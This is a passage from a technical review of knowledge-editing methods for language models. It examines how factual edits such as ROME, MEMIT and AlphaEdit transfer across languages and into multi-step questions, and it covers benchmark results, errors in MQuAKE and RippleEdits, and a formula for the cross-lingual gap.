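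> English to Chinese: (44.42 − 43.15) / (63.21 − 43.15) = 1.27 / 20.06 = 0.06
>
> Chinese to English: (19.55 − 19.50) / (75.47 − 19.50) = 0.05 / 55.97 = 0.001

On this reading, almost nothing transferred in either direction, and the apparent advantage of English edits comes from the higher Chinese baseline. This is an inference that the paper does not report. PMET's Chinese edits did change the model, since locality on unrelated Chinese questions was only 70.23% afterward. The calculation therefore uses PMET's score in the language it did not edit, where locality was 89.16% for Chinese and 95.45% for English.

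Other results in the paper support the inference without relying on PMET. When Hu and colleagues moved MEMIT to higher layers, the English score for English edits rose from 75.47% to 85.17%, but the Chinese score stayed at 44.32%. With batches of 100 edits instead of 1,000, English edits scored 82.83% in English and 42.93% in Chinese. If part of each edit were reaching Chinese, better English edits should have raised the Chinese score.

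The baseline for false answers is probably as high as 43% because the test supplies the correct earlier tokens, as many editing tests do. Llama 3's tokenizer also splits some Chinese characters into several tokens, and once the model has the first token, the next is often easy to predict.

Llama2-Chinese-7B shows the same pattern. Edits made in Chinese scored 30.27% in English with MEMIT and 29.46% with PMET. Edits made in English scored 39.79% in Chinese with MEMIT and 43.06% with PMET. PMET can't serve as a baseline for Qwen2-7B or Mistral-7B because it evidently damaged both models. It scored below 1% in both languages after English edits to Qwen2-7B, and its scores on Mistral-7B were also very low.

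The paper's own transfer score obscures these problems. Its values match the smaller of the two language scores divided by the larger, so two equally low scores look like perfect transfer. For Chinese MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B, this gives 19.55 / 63.21, or 31%. PMET gets 47% on the same test, although it installed almost nothing. The highest transfer score in the main results, 99.35%, belongs to AlphaEdit on Qwen2-7B, which got about 17% of the tokens right in both languages after Chinese edits.

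A native edit can also fail too badly to serve as a baseline. When tested in Chinese, Mistral-7B scored 6.99% after Chinese MEMIT edits and 33.85% after English ones. The English edits did better only because they did less damage to the model's Chinese. Locality on unrelated Chinese questions was 12.18% after the Chinese edits and 55.12% after the English ones.

Hu and colleagues also made each edit in both languages at once. On Llama3-8B, MEMIT then scored 63.21% in Chinese and 72.73% in English, almost the same as when each language was edited separately. Each language seems to have received its own edit, with little help or interference from the other. On Mistral-7B, the combined edits scored 6.73% in Chinese, just as low as after Chinese edits alone.

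The two 2026 papers report conflicting results for AlphaEdit and MEMIT. In Verma and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit succeeded and MEMIT failed, even in English. In Hu and colleagues' tests, MEMIT worked on Llama3-8B, while AlphaEdit scored 1.85% in Chinese after 1,000 Chinese edits. The papers used different batch sizes, facts and scoring rules, and slightly different versions of the model, so a low transfer score in one paper is weak evidence about a method in general.

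### Relatedness, script and shared names

Researchers often explain transfer by how closely two languages are related, but a shared script and shared spellings may also contribute. In Verma and colleagues' tests on Llama, German, a close relative of English, does far better than Hindi, Urdu or Chinese. German also uses the Latin alphabet and spells most personal names as English does. After an English edit, the model can therefore answer a question in German correctly by producing the same tokens, such as "Gweneth Howarth", whereas in Hindi it has to write the name in another script.

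Relatedness doesn't clearly rank the more distant languages either. Hindi and Urdu belong to the same language family as English, unlike Chinese. Verma and colleagues instead measure distance by grammatical structure, and consider Chinese closer to English than Hindi is, partly because of word order. Yet Chinese has the lowest share of the native gain in the AlphaEdit results.

Hindi and Urdu are a better test of whether relatedness is enough for edits to transfer easily, because they are very closely related and differ mainly in script and formal vocabulary. With ROME on Llama-3.1-8B, Hindi edits changed the preference in Urdu by 0.07, compared with 1.12 for native edits, and Urdu edits changed it in Hindi by 0.08, compared with 0.73. With AlphaEdit, Hindi edits changed the preference in Urdu by 0.71, about as much as native edits did, but Chinese edits had a similar effect. There is little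 sign with either method that relatedness helps when the scripts differ. Verma and colleagues also cite Ifergan and others, who found that edits transfer more strongly between languages that share a script.

Beniwal and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Edits to mBERT carried over between Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali, which the paper groups as "Indic" scripts even though each has its own characters. The task may explain the difference. Beniwal and colleagues tested fact-checking, where the model gives the same two labels in every language and only has to recognize the claim. In Verma and colleagues' tests, models had to assign a high probability to an answer in the script of the test language. A shared script could help a model recognize the subject, produce the answer, or both, and these studies don't separate the two effects.

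Testers could separate some of these factors by changing one at a time. Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so asking the same Serbian question in both scripts could test the effect of script alone. For German or Italian, scoring answers that keep their English spelling separately from those that don't would show how much of the transfer depends on shared names.

### Training data, direction and model size

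Most models are trained on less Urdu than English, German or Chinese, so the amount of data could explain some of the differences. But it doesn't explain why Urdu had a higher share of the native gain than Chinese with AlphaEdit. Llama2-Chinese-7B was further trained on large amounts of Chinese text but showed no more transfer than Llama3-8B. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of the extra training.

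Beniwal and colleagues varied the training data directly, but only in the fine-tuning before the edits. Hindi edits to BLOOM's first four layers scored 65.8% on Hindi claims after fine-tuning on English and 92.4% after fine-tuning on Hindi. The fine-tuning language therefore affects how well an edit works even in the language it was made in, and may account for some of the differences between the European and Indian languages in their results.

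Balancing the fine-tuning data, with more examples in the languages that were rarest in the original training, improved the scores for BLOOM but lowered them for XLM-RoBERTa.

Transfer also depends on the direction of the edit, but which direction transfers better depends on whether scores are compared directly or relative to those of edits made in the test language. In Wang and colleagues' tests of ROME on Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, Chinese edits scored 8.9% on reworded English questions, and English edits scored 6.8% in Chinese. Edits tested in the language they were made in scored 87.9% in English and 39.9% in Chinese. If the unedited model's exact-match score is near zero, as the results for fine-tuning suggest, Chinese edits achieved about 10% of the gain that English edits did in English, and English edits achieved about 17% of the gain that Chinese edits did in Chinese.

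The AlphaEdit results on Llama-3.1-8B show the same reversal. Chinese edits changed the preference by 0.76 in English, nearly five times the 0.16 that English edits achieved in Chinese, but as shares of the native gain, these are 10% and 14%. The raw changes help predict what a user will see, while the shares help judge how much of the possible effect was lost. A claim that edits transfer better in one direction is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is stated.

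In mBERT, English edits to the last layers reached Hindi better (71.3%) than Hindi edits reached English (59.3%), but this model had learned fact-checking only from English examples. Repeating the test after fine-tuning on Hindi examples would show whether edits transfer better from English in particular or from whichever language was used for fine-tuning.

These studies don't fairly compare models of different sizes. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B differ in their training data, tokenizers and number of layers as well as in size. Hu and colleagues used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Beniwal and colleagues tested BLOOM only in a reduced version, BLOOM-560M, because of limited computing power. To test the effect of size, researchers would need to make the same edits to several models from one family and choose which layers to edit for each model separately.

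## Testing questions that combine the edited fact with others

Someone who learns that Feynman married Gweneth Howarth, and knows that she was a designer, can work out his wife's occupation. Multi-step questions test whether an edited model can combine facts in the same way. Edited models usually do much worse on these questions than on reworded ones, even when the edit and the question are both in English. A tester therefore needs to know the size of this loss in one language before adding a second.

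### From the edit to a two-step question

A multi-step question comes from a chain of facts in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. After the Feynman edit, the chain is (Richard Feynman, wife, Gweneth Howarth) followed by (Gweneth Howarth, occupation, designer). The question "What did Richard Feynman's wife do for a living?" mentions only the first subject and the relations, so the model has to find the intermediate entity, Howarth.

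A wrong answer can have causes that have nothing to do with combining facts, so the tester first checks each step separately:

| Model | Question | Expected answer | If the model answers something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Who is Richard Feynman's wife? | Gweneth Howarth | The edit failed, so there is no new fact to combine |
| Unedited and edited | What did Gweneth Howarth do for a living? | Designer | The model never knew the second fact, or the edit damaged it |
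| Unedited | What did Richard Feynman's wife do for a living? | Mary Louise Bell's occupation | The model can't combine even the old facts, or it already answers "designer" |

The second check matters here because Howarth is much less famous than her husband. A model that has never learned her occupation will fail the two-step question even if the edit worked.

The Feynman edit changes the first step, but an edit can also change a later one. If someone changed Howarth's occupation from designer to botanist, the same question would test an edit to the second step, whose subject the question doesn't name. First-step and second-step edits fail for partly different reasons, so averaging their results can be misleading.

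### MQuAKE

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the *MQuAKE* test set from chains of two to four facts in Wikidata, a public database. They used 37 common relations and the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia, and dropped every chain containing a fact GPT-J could not recall. They then used ChatGPT to write three versions of the question for each chain.

In one chain of facts, Andrew Stanton created the film WALL-E, Stanton worked for Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. When asked for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, the edited model should answer Beijing instead of Emeryville. To do so, it has to combine both edits with the unedited fact that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow.

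The full set has 9,218 chains with false edits. A second part has 1,868 chains, each with one real update between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata, such as a new head of government.

Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J for one chain at a time, using 3,000 of the chains with false edits. The results below are percentages from a version of the paper that uses a subset corrected in September 2024, not the figures first published in 2023. The last column gives scores when examples in the prompt encouraged the model to write out the intermediate steps.

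| Method | Every single fact correct | Multi-step question | Multi-step question, steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, old answers | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After ROME edits, the model recalled every fact needed in 84.6% of the chains but correctly answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions. Even if all its correct answers came from chains where it recalled every fact, it combined the facts successfully in fewer than 9% of those chains.

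The first row shows how often GPT-J can combine facts from its original training. It counts the old answers as correct, so it is not a baseline for the edited models. The paper doesn't give the unedited model's score on the new answers, so some of the 7.4% may be luck.

A chain also counts as correct if the model correctly answers any one of three wordings of its question. A model with an independent 20% chance on each wording would pass 49% of the chains. Answers to similar questions tend to be right or wrong together, so the real increase is smaller, but a user who asks once should still expect lower accuracy than these scores.

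Splitting the results by the number of steps gives a less uniform picture. These are the scores with the steps written out:

| Method | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, old answers | 39.5 | 31.1 | 52.4 |
| MEND | 11.3 | 13.4 | 9.6 |
| ROME | 37.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| MEMIT | 23.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

On two-step questions, the model edited with ROME did almost as well with the new facts as the unedited model did with the old ones, but its score fell sharply on questions with three and four steps. Questions with more steps also tend to involve more edits, and ROME's score fell from 23.7% on questions with one edit to 5.0% on those with four. Reporting one-edit questions separately for each number of steps would show how much of the drop comes from the added steps themselves.

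The unedited model scores highest on four-step questions, which is odd if each step adds difficulty. Many of the longer chains end in a country, a continent or a language, and a model can often guess these answers without following the chain.

A correct final answer therefore doesn't prove that the model used the edit. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduces a stricter score, hop-wise accuracy, which also requires every intermediate answer to be correct. For the Feynman question, the model would have to name Gweneth Howarth before answering "designer". This score only works when the model writes out its steps in a fixed format, so it can't be used for direct answers.

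On the real updates, ROME installed every edit, but the model correctly answered only 0.3% of the multi-step questions directly and 11.3% when it wrote out the steps. With MEND, the model answered 38.2% correctly when it wrote out the steps. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND is particularly good at editing certain relations, such as head of state.

### Errors in MQuAKE and what they affect

The most serious error in the original 3,000 chains appears only when many edits are active at once. One chain may change a fact that another chain uses in its original form. For example, one edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while a different question depends on his real citizenship. A model that applies every edit correctly is then marked wrong on the second question.

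*DeepEdit* (2024) reports that such conflicts broke the expected answers of 998 chains when all 3,000 sets of edits were active, and offers a reduced set of 2,002. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, a different group from the one that built MQuAKE, confirmed the number and measured how it grows:

| Chains whose edits are active | Edited chains with a wrong expected answer |
|---|---|
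| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 265 |
| 2,000 | 619 |
| 3,000 | 998 |

This error therefore doesn't affect the results for one chain at a time, and the poor scores of ROME and MEMIT don't depend on it, but it does affect the comparison of methods with thousands of edits. Conflicts with unedited chains can be even more common, with 2,013 chains affected when only 100 are edited, but the original tests scored only the edited chains.

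The auditors also found 672 chains for which all three questions omit part of the chain. For one chain, the questions should ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three ask for Mohler's own religion. A correctly edited model can therefore fail these questions. These chains make up 22% of the set, so they could lower the score of a very good method but can't explain a score of 7%.

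The corrected subset of September 2024 removes the conflicts between edited chains but, according to the audit, keeps the incomplete questions and some duplicates. The remastered version uses a language model to rewrite the questions and, for each question, hides any stored edits that conflict with it. This works only for methods that keep edits in an external store, because a single edit can't be hidden once it is in the weights. For methods that change the weights, there is a separate set of 6,334 chains.

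Correcting errors in MQuAKE can change the gap between methods. In a test of two retrieval methods on Vicuna-7B with 1,000 edited chains, MeLLo scored 14.4% on the original set and 14.6% on the remastered one, while GWalk rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. A faulty answer key has less effect on a weak method's score because the method gives few correct answers that could be marked wrong. Comparisons of published MQuAKE scores need to account for the version of the set, the number of active edits and whether the test included unedited chains.

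### RippleEdits

MQuAKE tests one kind of consequence. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, designed RippleEdits to test six, including two things that should stay the same. Applied to Feynman, the categories are:

| Category | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Gweneth Howarth's husband? | Richard Feynman |
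| Compositionality I | What did Richard Feynman's wife do for a living? | Designer |
| Compositionality II | Who is the wife of Joan Feynman's brother? | Gweneth Howarth |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Dick Feynman's wife? | Gweneth Howarth |
| Preservation | Which wife did Richard Feynman have other than Gweneth Howarth? | Arline Greenbaum |
| Relation specificity | Who was Richard Feynman's mother? | Same as before the edit |

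The two compositionality categories differ in where the edit falls in the chain of facts. In the first, the edit comes first, and the answer is a fact about the new object. In the second, the model has to identify Feynman before it can use the edit, and the answer is the new object.

The set covers 54 relations and contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false edits to randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false edits to popular ones. The paper's abstract gives the total as 5,000, but the counts in the paper add up to 4,000. Each edit has an average of 19 to 27 test questions, depending on the group. The researchers checked a sample of 200 questions and found that all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

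Before scoring, Cohen and colleagues removed edits that had failed and questions that depended on facts the model couldn't state correctly. This makes failures easier to interpret, but each model is then tested on a different set of questions. For recent facts, 33% of the questions remained for GPT-J and 55% for GPT-3. A higher score for GPT-3, the larger model, could partly reflect which questions were left.

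The existing editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the part of the set. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on four categories, averaged over the three parts:

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

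No method was best on every test. The low scores for relation specificity are striking because the model could answer those questions before the edit and only had to keep its answers. Besides failing to update related facts, an edit can corrupt facts that should stay the same, such as when changing the model's answer about Feynman's wife also changes its answer about his mother.

In-context editing, which states the new fact before the question in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", did best overall. On average, it beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. LLaMA's most common remaining error was declining to answer, for example by calling the answer unknown. This accounted for 71% of 200 sampled failures with in-context editing and 45% with ROME.

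These results disagree with later ones on subject aliasing, where the question uses another name for the subject. Cohen and colleagues report at least 86.8% in every setting, whereas Cao and colleagues, using part of RippleEdits, got 1% and 5% with in-context editing. The two studies differed in filtering, prompts and scoring, so "RippleEdits accuracy" does not mean the same thing in both.

In-context editing also had an easy task here, because the prompt contained only one new fact, which was always relevant. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* reports running out of memory when all the edits of a large set were put into the prompt. With many edits, in-context editing therefore needs a way to select the relevant ones for each question.

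### Why the second step can miss the edit

The most common explanation starts from the order in which a model uses its layers. For the question about Feynman's wife's occupation, it runs as follows:

1. The early layers process "Richard Feynman" and bring up information about him.
2. By the middle layers, the model has combined this with "wife", and a hidden state contains something that stands for Gweneth Howarth.
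3. Later layers use that hidden state to look up her occupation.
4. The last layers turn the result into the word "designer".

Suppose that someone has changed Howarth's occupation to botanist by editing layer 5. The edit takes effect when a key for Howarth enters that layer. But the question doesn't contain her name, and the model identifies the wife only after layer 5, when the computation can't go back. Later layers may still contain the old occupation, so the model answers "designer". Eden Biran and others called this problem "hopping too late" in 2024.

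The edit to Feynman's wife is more likely to work. His name is in the question, so the edited layer receives a suitable key right away, and many layers remain for the second step, looking up Howarth's occupation. If the edit were in layer 20 of GPT-J's 28, few layers would remain for that lookup. The explanation therefore predicts that first-step edits work best in early layers and second-step edits in later ones.

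He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this with ROME on GPT-J. They used 240 two-step MQuAKE questions with an edit to the first step and 359 with an edit to the second. The prompt encouraged direct answers. They also tried writing the same fact into several layers, calculating each edit separately on the original model and then inserting all the edited layers at once. The last column is a locality score from 100 CounterFact edits. All results are percentages.

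| Edited layers | First-step edits | Second-step edits | Locality on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 20 | 27.5 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 38.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

The single-layer results match the prediction in both directions. Second-step edits still reached only 10% at layer 20, perhaps because keys in later layers depend more on wording. The cosine similarity between the keys for an edit prompt and its rewording fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

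### What the copies in six layers achieve

With copies in six layers, the average result for the two kinds of edit rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, which the paper presents as a 96% improvement. The gain came entirely from second-step edits, as the result for first-step edits, the kind in the Feynman example, fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

The side effects were severe. Locality dropped from 76.3% to 17.0%, and a measure of variety in the generated text fell from 621 to 290. The paper's conclusion describes language quality as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

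The damage may explain part of the gain. In a second-step edit, the correct answer to the two-step question is the new object. Suppose an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and the test asks which country has the world's tallest building. A model that now answers "Spain" to most questions about the location of buildings will be right without identifying the Burj Khalifa. A locality score of 17% means that the edited models often preferred the new object for unrelated subjects. He and colleagues could check for this by asking which country has the second-tallest building. If the model also answers "Spain" to that question, it isn't combining facts.

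With a first-step edit, the same tendency makes the model answer too soon. Asked what Feynman's wife did for a living, it may reply "Gweneth Howarth". He and colleagues estimated how often this happens by removing the intermediate entity from the candidate answers and counting correct answers again:

| Edited layers | Correct answers | Correct with the intermediate entity removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 125 |
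| 5 | 85 | 121 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23 | 52 |

After an edit to layer 5, removing the intermediate entity let the model answer as many questions correctly as it had before editing. In many failed cases, the model had apparently completed the second step, but the new object outranked the result, so hopping too late can't explain these failures. Copies in more layers strengthen the new object further, which fits the decline for first-step edits in the main results.

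In *KELE*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) propose a third cause, which is that the old fact remains in the model after the edit and leads it to give its original answer. In the Feynman example, the model would give Mary Louise Bell's occupation. After an edit, He and colleagues found the original answer among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases. But in Cohen and colleagues' samples of failed RippleEdits questions after ROME edits, the model gave the original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. More often it declined to answer or produced something wrong or unrelated. Those samples cover all six RippleEdits categories, so the share for multi-step questions alone could be different.

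### Do models really take the steps in order?

All of this assumes that the model finds the intermediate entity first and the final answer later. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on unedited GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. Its main tool, Patchscopes, copies a hidden state from the question into a different prompt and has the model continue the text. If the continuation mentions Gweneth Howarth, the hidden state presumably contained information about her.

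For two-step questions, the intermediate entity became readable before the final answer, which is the usual order. In Llama 3, the intermediate entity was first readable at the subject's name at layer 4.6 on average, and the final answer at the end of the question at layer 10.1. With four steps, this order reversed in Llama 3, with the final answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. The reversal is less clear in GPT-J, where the intermediate entities still come first on average for four-step questions, but those averages are based on only 42 questions.

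Liu and colleagues conclude that a model recalls many facts related to a long chain at once, rather than working through the chain one link at a time. Early layers bring up these facts, including some from the end of the chain, and attention in later layers selects among them. Liu and colleagues compare the early appearance of the final answer to intuition.

If a model can predict from the wording that a question about a citizen's official language probably has the answer "English", it may not use the intermediate facts, and editing one of them would then leave the answer unchanged. The paper didn't test edited models, so this is only a possibility. A researcher may also be able to read information from a hidden state that the model doesn't use. Disturbing early activations near the end of the question affected the answer considerably in GPT-J but much less in Llama 3.

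A study of individual attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention sub-layer, supports the usual order, again for two-step questions. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) intervened on GPT-2 Large in 100 cases and measured how much each component contributed to the intermediate entity and to the final answer. Heads that mainly affected the intermediate entity tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly affected the answer, although many heads contributed to both. In one example they examined in detail, some components in the middle and late layers were active for the two-step question but not for the matching single-step question.

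The three studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. All are consistent with models working through two-step questions in order, and He and colleagues made edits only for questions of that kind. The studies disagree about whether models also do this for questions with more steps, for which only Liu and colleagues have direct evidence. Nobody has yet tracked the order of the steps in the same model before and after an edit.

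Unedited models also often fail to combine facts they know. When GPT-J answered both single steps of a two-step question correctly, it answered the combined question correctly 44% of the time, and Llama 3 did so 59% of the time. For four-step questions, the rates were 19% and 41%. Even a perfect edit presumably wouldn't fix this weakness, so 44% is a better reference point than 100% for GPT-J's score of 28% on first-step edits.

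### What raises the scores

Zhao and colleagues compared several methods that change the weights on the corrected MQuAKE subset. CaKE, an earlier method, writes artificial multi-step examples for the new fact and trains the model on them. Their own method, MCircKE, first identifies the connections that contribute most to a multi-step question and then trains small added weights only in those parts of the network. These are the results for GPT-J, in percent:

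| Method | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps | Single facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 12.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 47.6 |
| ROME | 32.9 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 52.5 |
| CaKE | 61.8 | 46.8 | 62.6 | 85.3 |
| MCircKE | 64.6 | 49.4 | 66.3 | 85.2 |

The two newer methods, MCircKE and CaKE, did far better than ROME, but MCircKE's lead over CaKE was small in this model. On GPT-2 Large the lead was larger, at 50.4% to 35.0% overall. ROME and LoRA also scored much lower on the single facts, so some of their errors on the combined questions come from edits that had already failed on the single fact.

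MCircKE finds the relevant connections by joining the facts of a chain into a multi-step prompt, which requires knowing in advance which facts people will combine. An ordinary editor wouldn't have this advantage, since someone who corrects the name of Feynman's wife can't know whether the next question will be about her work, her birthplace or her nationality. A fairer test would choose the connections using one chain and ask about another. In the locality test, scores on two general knowledge benchmarks changed by less than half a point, but such benchmarks contain few questions close to the edited facts.

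Having the model write out its steps addresses the problem more directly. Once the text contains "Richard Feynman's wife is Gweneth Howarth", the model processes her name through every layer, including an early layer with an edit about her. This fits the rise in ROME's MQuAKE score from 7.4% to 19.9%. Written steps can't help, though, if the model makes a mistake in one of them.

MeLLo, a method by Zhong and colleagues, combines written steps with an external store of edited facts. The model splits the question into simple ones and drafts an answer to each. A search program then fetches the most similar edited fact, and the model replaces its draft if the two contradict each other. When the store held the edits for one chain, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the MQuAKE questions on GPT-J, almost as many as the unedited model answered with the old facts. On GPT-3.5, it answered 52.1%.

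Its weakness is the search. With GPT-3.5, the results in percent changed as follows when the store grew:

| Chains with edits in the store | All needed edits found | Multi-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1 | 52.1 |
| 100 | 68.5 | 35.3 |
| 1,000 | 62.0 | 31.8 |
| 3,000 | 59.7 | 30.9 |

If a correct answer requires finding every edit, then when the model found them all, it answered correctly 59% of the time with the smallest store (52.1/88.1) and 52% with the largest. Had that share stayed at 59%, the score with the largest store would have been about 35% instead of 30.9%. So roughly four-fifths of the 21-point decline comes from worse search, and the rest from worse use of the edits the model found. The paper states that MeLLo correctly answers 73.1% of the questions for which it finds every edit, but its own table rules this out for all four store sizes. The number may date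 from before the test set was corrected.

### The edit in one language, the question in another

After an English edit, an Italian speaker might ask, "Che lavoro faceva la moglie di Richard Feynman?" A wrong answer could mean that the edit didn't carry over to Italian, that the model can't combine the edited fact with Howarth's occupation, or that it doesn't know her occupation in Italian. The tester has to repeat the checks on single facts in Italian, since a model may know a fact in only one language.

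The following invented scores, in percent, separate the effect of the language from that of the extra step. They cover only chains whose unedited facts the model knows in both languages:

| Test | English questions | Italian questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step question after the English edit | 95 | 60 |
| Two-step question after the English edit | 30 | 12 |
| Two-step question before the edit, old answers | 45 | 35 |

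Changing only the language keeps 63% of the successes (60/95), and adding only a step keeps 32% (30/95). If the two losses were independent, about 19% of the Italian two-step questions would succeed (95 × 0.63 × 0.32), but only 12% do. This is partly because the model is worse at combining facts in Italian even without an edit. Multiplying 19 by 35/45 to account for this lowers the expected score to about 15%. Only the remaining three points would be evidence that an edit from another language is especially hard to combine with other facts, and a difference that small could be chance.

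An edit made in Italian provides another control. If it also gives 12% on the Italian two-step questions, the English edit did just as well, and a better way to transfer edits between languages wouldn't help much.

Multiplying the losses assumes that the single-step question accurately measures what reached the second language, which isn't always true. To answer the single-step question in Hindi, the model has to write Gweneth Howarth's name in another script, while the two-step question only requires the Hindi word for a designer. A model could therefore fail the first and pass the second, because the edit reached its internal representation of Howarth but didn't enable it to spell her name. In such cases, a two-step question may detect transfer that the single-step question misses. This doesn't apply to second-step edits, because the answer to the two-step question is then the new object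 itself.

Word order could matter too. In the Italian question, the words for "work" and "wife" both come before Feynman's name, so the hidden state at the name can already reflect the whole chain. In English, "wife" comes after the name. The model may therefore identify the intermediate entity at a different token and layer in each language, so an edit at a layer that suits English might come too late or too early in Italian. Applying Patchscopes to translated questions could test this.

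CroLin-MQuAKE reverses the arrangement, with edits in various languages and questions in English. This suits methods that keep edits in a store, because the search has to match an English question to, say, a German sentence about Feynman's wife. Three runs on the same questions can separate the losses:

1. Let the method search for the German fact as usual.
2. Put the correct German fact into the prompt by hand.
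3. Put the same fact into the prompt in English.

The difference between the first two runs is the loss from retrieval, and the difference between the last two is the loss from using a fact in another language. Asking the single-step question in the third run as well shows the loss from the extra step when neither retrieval nor language affects the result.

Khandelwal and colleagues translated only one edit per example, so a comparison between languages is cleaner on the 1,093 of the 3,000 false updates that contain a single edit, or on the 1,868 real updates. The full sets of false and real updates are the same sizes as the MQuAKE sets they come from, so they may have inherited incomplete questions and conflicting edits. If a question mistakenly asks for Albert Mohler's religion instead of his employer's, translation repeats the error in every language, and the error looks like a model's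 failure to combine facts.

MLaKE has multi-step questions in five languages, so testers can also use it to ask questions in languages other than English. Even if its chains of facts differ between languages, testers can measure how much the extra step lowers accuracy by comparing single-step and two-step questions within each language.

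## Finding out why an edit did not reach another language

Scores for English and native edits show how much of an edit is missing in Italian, but not what went wrong inside the model. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate the change to the weights with a formula, which also gives the exact effect of an English edit on the edited layer when the key comes from an Italian question. Fine-tuning and in-context editing have no such formula, so the measurements below don't apply to them.

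At the edited layer, an edit can fail to carry over to Italian because the Italian key retrieves very little of the change, or because it retrieves much of it but the change points in the wrong direction for Italian. Verma and colleagues derived a formula that measures both problems.

### What the edited layer adds for an Italian question

Let k₁ and k₂ be the keys for Feynman in English and Italian. Let r₁ be the residual that the English edit wrote, and r₂ the residual that a native Italian edit would have written. After the English edit, the layer's output for the Italian key is:

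> Wk₂ + αr₁, where α = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The number α, which the paper calls the propagation scalar, is the same ratio that determines how much of an edit a reworded question retrieves. A native edit would have produced Wk₂ + r₂. The difference is the gap:

> g = r₂ − αr₁

The next step splits r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part perpendicular to it, r₂ = γr₁ + r₂⊥, where γ = (r₁ · r₂)/‖r₁‖². Substituting this gives g = (γ − α)r₁ + r₂⊥. The two terms are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and dividing by ‖r₁‖² gives:

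> ‖g‖²/‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + (‖r₂⊥‖/‖r₁‖)²

The first term depends on how much of the edit the Italian key retrieves, and the second depends on the direction of the change. A better match between the keys can reduce the first term but not the second. The ideal value of α is γ, which may be well below 1. Without an edit, α is 0 and the first term is γ², so if α is larger than 2γ, the English edit leaves the layer's output further from the native target than no edit would.

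The two-dimensional example of a ROME edit had r₁ = (−2, 2). Suppose that the Italian key is (1, 1), which retrieves 0.75 of the residual, and that a native edit would need r₂ = (0, 2):

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the English edit, αr₁ | 0.75 × (−2, 2) | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| Gap, g | (0, 2) − (−1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| γ | (−2 × 0 + 2 × 2) / 8 | 0.5 |
| Perpendicular part, r₂⊥ | (0, 2) − 0.5 × (−2, 2) | (1, 1) |
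| Squared relative gap | (0.5 − 0.75)² + 2/8 | 0.3125 |

Dividing the squared length of g by 8 also gives 0.3125, so the relative gap is about 0.56. Without the edit, it would be 0.71.

### The averages for four languages

Verma and colleagues measured these quantities for ROME edits to layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, with English as the edit language and facts from CounterFact. The last two columns are calculated from their averages:

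| Test language | α | γ | Perpendicular part | Relative gap | Gap without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

For German, the squared gap is (0.470 − 0.212)² + 0.913², or 0.067 + 0.834, so the gap is 0.95. The perpendicular part accounts for 93% of the squared gap. Even if α matched γ exactly, the gap would fall only to 0.91. In the other three languages, the English edit hardly changes the distance to the native target.

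The formula holds for single facts, but these calculations use averages. The length of a vector is a convex function, so the average gap over individual facts is at least as large as the gap calculated from the averages. The values in the table are therefore minimum estimates.

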